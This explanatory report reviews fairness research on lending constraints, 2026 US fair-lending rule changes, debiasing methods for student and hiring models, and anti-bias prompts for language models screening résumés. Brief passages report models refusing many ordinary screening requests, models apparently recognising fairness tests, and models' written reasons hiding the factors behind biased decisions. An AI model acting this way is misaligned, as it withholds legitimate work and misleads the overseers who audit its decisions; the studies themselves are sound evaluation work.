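The lender reaches equal approval rates in both the second and third rows. In the second row the constraint helps the group, because the additional borrowers repay 75% of the time. In the third row it adds 30 borrowers who repay only 40% of the time, and their defaults outweigh everyone else's gains.

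Equal opportunity can also have either effect. In this example, 51 of the 100 people would repay a loan. The lender approves 35%, 65% and 88% of those 51 in the three rows, so the effect again depends on the rate the lender has to match. Liu and colleagues prove that neither constraint is always better for the group than the other. Lending without a constraint never lowers the group's average score as long as a loan needs a higher probability of repayment to be profitable for the lender than to raise the borrower's expected score.

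The model makes strong assumptions. It covers a single round of lending, leaves the scores of refused applicants unchanged and treats the credit score as the only thing that matters to a borrower. A family that buys a car with a loan and keeps a job because of it may be better off even if its score later falls. The model also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repayment. If the lender underestimates that probability for a group, constraints are more likely to help. For example, if the 30 applicants recorded as having a 40% chance of repaying really had a 75% chance, the third row would show a gain of 19.9 points, the best result in the table.

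Later simulations follow borrowers over a longer period. Fang and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues (2025) let loan demand and the mix of applicants change in response to lending, and find that a constraint designed for a single point in time can have unintended effects on different groups later. The third row suggests one way this could happen. Twenty-five people would return with scores 150 points lower, and if the lender then refused them, they could not use a new loan to rebuild their scores.

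### Incentives to build better models

A parity rule may also make lenders less willing to pay for more accurate models. Suppose better data costs $700,000 and would raise a lender's profits by $1 million before that cost. Under strict parity, the lender can't act on everything it learns, because it has to keep the two groups' approval rates equal. If that reduces the benefit to $600,000, the lender won't buy the data, and it will continue to refuse reliable applicants in both groups whom the data would have identified.

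Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) developed this argument in a theoretical model. Fang and colleagues summarise it as a warning that parity rules can make everyone worse off, including the protected group. The argument applies only weakly to American fair lending programmes, which have never had to reach parity. Many reject any alternative that performs worse, so they do little to reduce a lender's returns from accuracy. The argument would matter more if a legislature required equal approval rates, and how much more would depend on how far the rule reduced the return on better data.

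### US rules at the end of 2026

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed the test and declared that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

The CFPB argues that ECOA has no wording about the effects of a lender's practices, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. Its opponents cite the law's history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as the lender's motives. The CFPB also argues that disparate impact liability can lead lenders to take race or sex into account, which is the legal bind described above. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the agency received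 on the proposal opposed it.

Lenders could previously avoid this dilemma by running special purpose credit programmes for groups that would otherwise probably be refused credit or pay more for it. Under the same rule, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

Federal enforcement had already weakened. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

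Disparate treatment remains illegal. Mortgage applicants can also still bring disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. For credit cards, car loans and other credit, the law is less certain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, while the CFPB said in its proposal that no court had specifically ruled on the question.

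Two lawsuits could settle the matter. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October.

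States can still enforce their own laws. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders are also contesting some of these laws. The Mortgage Bankers Association objects to New Jersey's rule because, it says, the rule would push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

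Black and colleagues collected their interviews before the CFPB's rule was final, so there is no comparable evidence on whether lenders have since reduced their testing. Interviewees gave good reason to expect a reduction. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the bank would not review its models for discrimination at all.

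## Tests of debiasing methods on student, hiring and public data

Organisations rarely make the same decisions both with and without a fairness rule, so their records seldom isolate the rule's effect. The pymetrics data, for instance, include no applicants screened without a fairness rule. Researchers can make this comparison with stored data by training a model, applying a correction, and running both versions on people who were not in the training data. This shows how the correction changes the predictions and which groups the errors affect. However, researchers treat the recorded outcomes as correct, even where those outcomes reflect discrimination.

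### An early warning system for students

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students are unlikely to finish, so advisers can contact them early. The college usually cannot see or change the vendor's model, so it can only adjust the outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. About 42% of the records were for international students.

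The researchers could not experiment on the college's system, so they built a research model of the same general type. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to set up the corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138. To imitate a vendor contract, they applied the corrections without inspecting, altering or retraining the model. The corrections could use its scores, each student's group and past outcomes, and one also used other student data. The researchers cannot confirm that their model's predictions resemble those of the college's system, so the exact percentages apply only to the research model.

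The label was whether a student completed the programme in the permitted time. Students who transferred to another institution, failed or ran out of money all counted as unsuccessful. "Struggling" below means unsuccessful in this sense. Students the model predicts will be unsuccessful are flagged for an adviser, and struggling students who are not flagged get no early contact.

| Correction | How it changes the predictions |
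|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for a single cut-off that balances equal flag rates against accuracy |
| Decoupled classifiers | Fits a small separate model to each group's scores |
| Reject option | Among students with scores near the cut-off, predicts success for the disadvantaged group and flags everyone else |
| Modification with bias scores (MBS) | Reverses the predictions that look most biased until the gap in error rates is small |
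| Bias mitigation | Uses a substitute model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then changes some predictions for the disadvantaged group |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) | Gives each group its own cut-off so that about half of each group is flagged |

The researchers dropped a seventh method because it works only for two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing even then. They adapted several of the others, so a poor result may be due to their version rather than the published method.

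The next table gives the results when each correction tried to make the system fairer between domestic and international students.

| Correction | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
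| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| MBS | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| GBCP | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The published error rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students succeeded, so some difference in flag rates is to be expected. Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions. GBCP brought the flag rates close together, but because the researchers chose a 50% target, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. A college could use the same method to flag about 18% of each group without changing the total caseload, but it would then flag more international students who were doing well and miss more domestic students who were not.

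### When the smallest group is not the disadvantaged one

Reject option and bias mitigation both take the disadvantaged group as an input. The researchers' code chose the smallest group. When the groups were domestic and international students, it chose international students, although the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. Both corrections therefore widened the gap in flag rates from 16 percentage points to about 20.

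Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, and every change took an international student off the advisers' list. Judging by the published rates, roughly 580 of those 706 students were struggling. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random starting points and got the same result each time, because the order of group sizes never changes.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option narrowed the gap to about 9 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose to 50%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because other parts of the code were also written on the assumption that the disadvantaged group was a small minority.

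Even if the right group were chosen, these methods would still treat a prediction of success as the favourable result, although it is unfavourable for a student who needs an adviser. When the "wrong" group was chosen, reject option still identified more of the struggling domestic students than the uncorrected model did. Whether it favoured international students depends on whether being flagged mainly brings help or stigma, which the data do not show.

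The results for gender include a clear case of levelling down. Before correction, the model needlessly flagged 6.9% of successful men and 3.4% of successful women. MBS almost closed this gap by flagging far fewer people, which reduced the figures to 0.5% and 0.2%. But the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students persist or get worse.

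The test data included only 42 students in the "unknown gender" category, which combines non-binary students with those who gave no answer. The uncorrected model needlessly flagged six of the 18 who succeeded. Reject option, which treated this group as disadvantaged, removed one needless flag but missed three more struggling students. Students in this group were probably worse served than men and women, but the group is too small to show by how much. Their true rate of needless flags could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 57%.

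### A hiring test with measured discrimination

The Ontario researchers could not tell which recorded outcomes resulted from unfair treatment. A field experiment can provide that information. For a study published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent employers in American cities about 40,000 résumés for invented applicants of different ages. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, compared with 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the researchers had designed the age groups to be equally qualified, the difference measures age discrimination.

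In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate these employers. They then tried a common correction, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants in the test data. The researchers measured fairness by the gap between the two age groups' false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share of its applicants not meriting a callback whom the model selected anyway. A positive gap favours younger applicants.

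Without a correction, the gap for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was 3.8 percentage points. Equalising the callback rates appeared to change it to −3.1 points, a slight advantage for older applicants. But this test used the employers' decisions as the right answers, so if an employer had rejected a good older applicant or called back a weaker young one because of age, the test counted the same decision by the model as correct.

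In an example with numbers the researchers invented, employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a model selected 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. But another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks. The model selected 15 people from each of these groups of 20. With the labels corrected, it wrongly selected 45 of the 120 younger applicants who should have been rejected and 5 of the 80 older ones, a gap of 31 points.

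To correct the real labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. They trained another random forest on the résumés and used it to predict each applicant's chance twice, once with their real age group and once with the other. If an applicant's predicted chance was 22% as a younger person and 15% as an older one, the estimated effect of being younger was 7 percentage points. The procedure then took a callback from the younger applicant with the largest effect and gave one to an older applicant, repeating this until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The printed algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest effects. This contradicts the stated aim of changing the decisions that age influenced most and may be a misprint.

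The table shows the random forest's gap in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers removed older applicants who had received callbacks until discrimination in the data had roughly doubled.

| Correction to the training data | Labels used in the test | Gap, original data | Gap, discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal callback rates | Employers' decisions | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Equal callback rates | Repaired | 4.2 | 13.3 |
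| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 | 4.9 |

For a neural network trained on equalised callback rates, the gap measured with repaired labels was 9.5 points, which the paper's summary reports as a remaining disparity of about 10 points. Equalising the rates failed because it changed how many older applicants were in the data but not how employers had judged those who remained. The model could still learn to reject the older applicants whom employers had rejected unfairly.

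Training on repaired labels cut the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its AUC, a measure of ranking ability, by about one point. The models were already weak, with AUCs of 0.59 or less, where 0.5 is chance. The result is also somewhat circular, because the same procedure repaired both the training and test labels, and nobody observed which applicants would have been good employees. The paper does not test the uncorrected model on repaired labels, so it does not show whether equalising callback rates helped older applicants a little or not at all.

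An ordinary employer could not simply copy the repair, because it relies on the experiment's designers knowing that the callback rates should have been equal. Real applicants of different ages may differ in their qualifications. The researchers imitated such a difference by resampling the data so that 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. With equalised callback rates, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against employers' decisions, but younger applicants by 27 points when measured against the repaired labels.

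### Comparisons across many datasets

Larger comparisons are less detailed but show how often a correction works. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 methods to eight prediction tasks from five public datasets, including the COMPAS records. Averaged over four fairness measures, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases. They reduced the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. In a quarter of cases, both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

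The study also compared the methods with a deliberately crude method that randomly replaces some predictions with the most common answer. This makes a model's predictions more equal but less useful to everyone, so any worthwhile correction should do better. Reweighting, which later failed in Amsterdam's live pilot, had the best record. In 77% of runs, it either improved both fairness and performance or gave a better trade-off than the crude method.

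Cruz and Hardt (2023) questioned how researchers had been ranking debiasing methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, they trained about 11,000 models on American census and health survey data and tried to bring them close to equalized odds. No other method they tested did better than taking the most accurate model and giving each group its own cut-off, though they did not test reweighting.

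Cruz and Hardt identify two errors behind earlier claims that more complicated methods were better. Some studies compared corrections applied to different underlying models, so a method could perform better because its model was already more accurate. Others compared a method that reached exact equality with one that reached only approximate equality, which reduces accuracy less. To remove the first problem, they reset each constrained model's group cut-offs to maximise accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were.

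Cruz and Hardt left out two datasets that Chen and colleagues had used, COMPAS and German credit. Other researchers had found serious errors in the COMPAS data, and the German credit dataset has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and no reliable information on sex. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether error rates ought to be equal. The method that performed best is also the legally riskiest for American employers and lenders.

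More recent work also finds that a debiasing method's results depend on how well it fits the problem. *FairSelect* (2026) reports that methods reduced disparities in data built to fit their assumptions, and that combining methods generally achieved more than using one. Some large reductions, however, came with a large loss of accuracy. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), only 3 of 13 methods narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on a set of celebrity photographs, and two of those three also lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. This is the same levelling down, though in classifying photographs rather than allocating jobs or loans.

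### Correcting a disparity that is already small

A correction can also widen the gap between groups when that gap was small to start with. Narla (2026), an independent researcher, tests this in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, using a free tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group. The data cover criminal justice, income, law students, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and schools. Narla measures the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

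The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. Each case is one type of model applied to one dataset. The table gives some examples, in percentage points.

| Case | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law students, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all racial groups | 54.5 | 71.4 |
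| The same, only groups with at least 30 people | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| School mathematics, random forest, cut-offs chosen on training data | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, cut-offs chosen on held-out data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The five failures among the high-disparity cases were mostly measurement problems. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The selection rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so a single prediction can determine the largest gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved.

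The last failure came from choosing the cut-offs on the training data. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores are much more confident for those people than for new people, and cut-offs chosen on the training scores work badly on anyone else. Narla set aside a quarter of the training records and chose the cut-offs on those, and the gap almost disappeared. The two other types of model improved less with held-out data than they had with the training data.

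The evidence that corrections harm nearly fair models is weaker. None of the four cases involves race, sex or age. Two compare borrowers by income, and in the one where the gap grew, it rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two compare types of farm business, such as partnerships and corporations.

The farm loan results also depend on how the gap is measured. With gradient boosting, the uncorrected model predicted default for only about 2% of businesses, so the gap in percentage points could not be large, but it flagged partnerships only 0.65 times as often as corporations. After the correction, it flagged between 16% and 19% of each type of business, and the ratio was 1.04. The gap had grown in percentage points, but the ratio had moved close to equality. The corrected model also predicted far more defaults than occurred, as only 5% of businesses defaulted. Some or all of the increase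 in predicted defaults may have nothing to do with the fairness constraint, because the tool also changed the goal used to choose the cut-offs.

Something similar happened with consumer loans. Before correction, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, twice the real rate. If a lender acted on these predictions, low-income borrowers would be refused about as often as richer ones, but they would get fewer loans than before the correction.

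The counts are small. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law student data, and counting it once changes 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. Even if all 18 high- and low-disparity cases were independent, chance would produce a contrast at least this strong about one time in five. A gap close to zero also has little room to fall, so random variation alone will tend to increase it. Narla's advice to measure the disparity before correcting it is still sensible, because measuring it takes little effort.

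### Outcomes missing from the records

Comparisons of group averages can overlook unequal treatment of individuals. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) searched a neural network trained on census data for cases in which changing only a person's protected attributes changed the prediction. They found 2,245. Retraining the network on the problem cases, together with rules limiting its behaviour, reduced the number to about 770. A model can pass this test and still disadvantage a group through proxies, so group measures are still needed.

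Stored records also lack outcomes for people whom a lender or employer turned away. If a correction would have accepted some of them, researchers cannot check whether they would have repaid the loan or done the job well. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose that lenders occasionally approve people a little below the cut-off and use the results to improve the model. Limiting how far below the cut-off they go would keep losses down. A lender could also start with a very small loan, or an employer with an internship, although someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one.

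Colleges learn what happens to the students they do not flag, but the Ontario data do not record which students took part in the support programmes the college had run for years. Some students may have succeeded because an adviser helped them, so flagging a similar student would count as a mistake in these data.

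## Language models told not to discriminate

An employer can also paste an application into a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the person. The easiest fairness rule to add is an anti-bias prompt, an instruction to ignore race, sex and similar attributes. It requires no training data, no record of applicants' race and no access to the model's inner workings. Anti-bias prompts removed most of the measured bias in early tests, but large gaps remained in later tests that used more realistic prompts.

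### The paired-résumé test

Most of this evidence comes from the method Kline and colleagues used to test American employers. Researchers make copies of one application that differ only in the name or another signal of group membership, so a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the signal. The method suits language models because the same model can judge each copy with no memory of the others, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times.

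Only the pairs that receive different decisions affect the result. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. In 953 pairs the model approved only the white-named applicant, and in 443 it approved only the Black-named one. The gap in approval rates is therefore:

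(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

That is about the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. The test does not show whether a model picks good workers, and names signal class as well as race.

### A prompt that seemed to work

The case for anti-bias prompts rests largely on work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make a job offer, approve a loan or grant a visa. Each question described a person in about a paragraph and had 135 versions, one for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races.

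Each attribute's score was the change it made to the log odds of a "yes", compared with a white man of 60. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Without any instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were smaller when a name signalled race than when the question stated it.

The researchers then added instructions to the questions. One said that discrimination was illegal. Another asked the model to decide as if it had seen a profile with all protected characteristics removed. With either of these, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the model was not simply giving everyone the same answer. Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that real decisions often involve longer documents,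 such as résumés, which could change the results.

### Company details bring the gaps back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested anti-bias prompts on real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns and asked seven models whether to interview each person. Every request included one of four anti-bias prompts:

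- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stronger warning, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring or penalising any group
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which warned that a language model might consistently favour one group even with good intentions

The gaps were small when the job description was simple. The researchers then added Meta's name as the employer, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the average gap across the four prompts, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black applicants or women.

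| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta details | Gender gap, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The wording of the anti-bias prompt mattered, but no version was reliably best. Mistral's race gap was 4 points with the stronger warning and 13 to 15 with the other three versions. Gemini's was 11 points with the stronger warning and 6 with the reminder about the law.

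Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gaps in three commercial models to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps rose again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the researchers also told the models that the job was highly competitive and to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

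When few applicants are accepted, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of white applicants in the competitive setting. The impact ratio for white applicants was 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

An employer that followed these recommendations would treat equally qualified people differently by race, which is disparate treatment whichever group benefits. The models showed this preference even though nobody had chosen it and the prompts told them not to discriminate.

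Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted those statements and retested the commercial models. The study has no results for the realistic setting without an anti-bias prompt, so it shows that large gaps remained despite the prompts, but not whether the prompts reduced them.

### College names and written reasons

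Removing names and pronouns did not fully hide race from the models. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to résumés without names, saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. With the Meta details, Mistral and the smaller Gemma-3 model each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by an average of about 7.6 points.

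A college's name also indicates prestige and region, so this gap may not be about race. The researchers' best evidence that it is about race is that their repair, described below, removed most of the college gap too, even though they built the repair using names in unrelated texts.

The models' written explanations gave no sign of the bias. Where models that explained their decisions showed a significant gap, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed, and again found none.

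In one example, the model evaluated the same résumé, from an IT specialist with a military background, under two names. It called Tamika Williams's government experience transferable and recommended an interview, but counted the same experience against Todd Baker and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only one, so reading a model's reasons is a poor way to audit it. An employer needs to compare its decisions on matched applications.

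### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that moving along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. The repair works like this at each layer:

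1. Run the model on texts about white people and texts about Black people, and average the internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result, scaled to length 1, is the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. For every new input v, move its position along u to b and leave everything else unchanged.

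The researchers do the same for gender. In symbols, where v·u is the input's position along the direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 5 and 1, so the midpoint is 3. An applicant with v = (4, 2) has a position of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. This is 1 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.4, 1.2) and a new position of 3. An applicant who starts at 2 would move up to 3, so the two no longer differ along u. Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

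The table shows average interview rates with the Meta details, before and after the edit. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | White, before → after | Black, before → after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% → 33% | 46% → 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% → 67% | 59% → 67% | −3.7 |
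| Gemma-3 27B | 81% → 86% | 85% → 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79% → 80% | 81% → 79% | −0.5 |

Averaged over the four prompts, the remaining gap was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Some individual prompts left larger gaps, and with one, the smaller Gemma-3 model still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The models reached equal interview rates in different ways. Mistral interviewed far fewer Black applicants and no more white ones, while the smaller Gemma-3 model interviewed more of both. The two groups should have the same rate because their résumés are identical, but the paired test cannot show whether that rate should be 33% or 46%. An employer using this method would need to check separately that the edited model still chooses suitable people.

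The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers. Employers have that access with a downloadable model such as Mistral or Gemma, but only the developer could edit GPT-4o or Claude, which employers use over the internet. The study covered two races, two genders and one occupation, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

### Removing names

Employers that can't edit a model can hide the applicant's name from it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared hiding names with using an anti-bias prompt. They took 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare, used Claude to convert them to the standard Japanese format, and paired each one with 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

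Without an anti-bias prompt, female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. Instructing the models in Japanese to disregard the name and gender, and not to guess gender from the name, reduced the average difference only to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better.

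Software that replaced each name with a placeholder necessarily removed the difference, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Any remaining difference in their scores was random variation. Real applications would still contain other clues, such as colleges, memberships or dialect.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its own safety filter, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. An employer that added such a filter without testing it could lose many applications.

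### Job offers and pay

A model can favour women when choosing whom to hire and men when setting pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked several models to act as a hiring manager. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Most of the models still offered women lower pay, but the overall difference was under 3 cents on the dollar. The paper is based on a 2024 thesis and covers models that are now old, including the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind ChatGPT.

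The researchers tried asking the models for reasons and telling them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither method consistently reduced the gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, looked at pay in more detail, using 2,484 résumés and five older models. Each résumé had a male version, with a man's name, title and pronouns and words such as "decisive", and a female version, with the equivalent details for a woman and words such as "empathetic". Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. In half of the tests, the prompt described the model as a senior expert who had received fairness training. With that prompt, the percentage gap was slightly smaller in three models and larger in the other two.

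To separate the causes, the researchers swapped the names and the descriptions on 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate every time. When the description stayed the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models if the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one if it described the senior expert. The name, title and pronouns had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini under either prompt, so its pay gap came mainly from the wording of the descriptions, and hiding names would not close it.

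### Which groups the models favour

Earlier studies of résumé-ranking software found a preference for white-associated names. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which three such models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Those were embedding models, which turn text into numbers to match résumés to a job description. They do not answer questions as a chatbot does, so their results may not apply to the models in this section.

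The direction of bias in chatbot models seems to have changed around 2024. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job postings, without an anti-bias prompt. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and none favoured white names. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

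The most recent tests have produced conflicting results on whether any gap remains. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. It changed only the names, and none of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gap much above half a point in either direction.

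In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) explicitly gave the models each applicant's race and sex. All 18 models rated Black applicants for a management job higher than white applicants, by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. Women scored 0.4 points higher than men, and people with degrees scored 2.1 points higher than people without. White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 92.7, which was 3.7 points below Black women with degrees.

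The studies may disagree in large part because they signalled race differently, since Tamkin and colleagues also found larger gaps when they stated race. Résumés usually contain a name and rarely state race, so the name test is more realistic. But Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 profiles for each type of decision. Their short prompts also left out the company details that brought back large gaps in models that had looked fair, so their result does not show that the newer models would treat people equally in a real hiring system. These results may not apply to the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since.

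A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal ranks to identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore varied the quality of the applications, which made the test harder to spot, and still found no racial gap. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial or gender difference they measured.

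### Whether safety training over-corrects

Over-correction may explain the change in direction. Developers train models after their initial training to be helpful and to avoid racist or sexist answers, and this may have taught the models to favour the groups it was meant to protect. Tamkin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. They also suggested that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter.

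The later evidence is consistent with over-correction but does not establish it. Gao and colleagues point to the change between generations of models, but newer models also differ in their training data, size and design. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the strongest preference for women in commercial Western models with extensive safety training, and a weaker one in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

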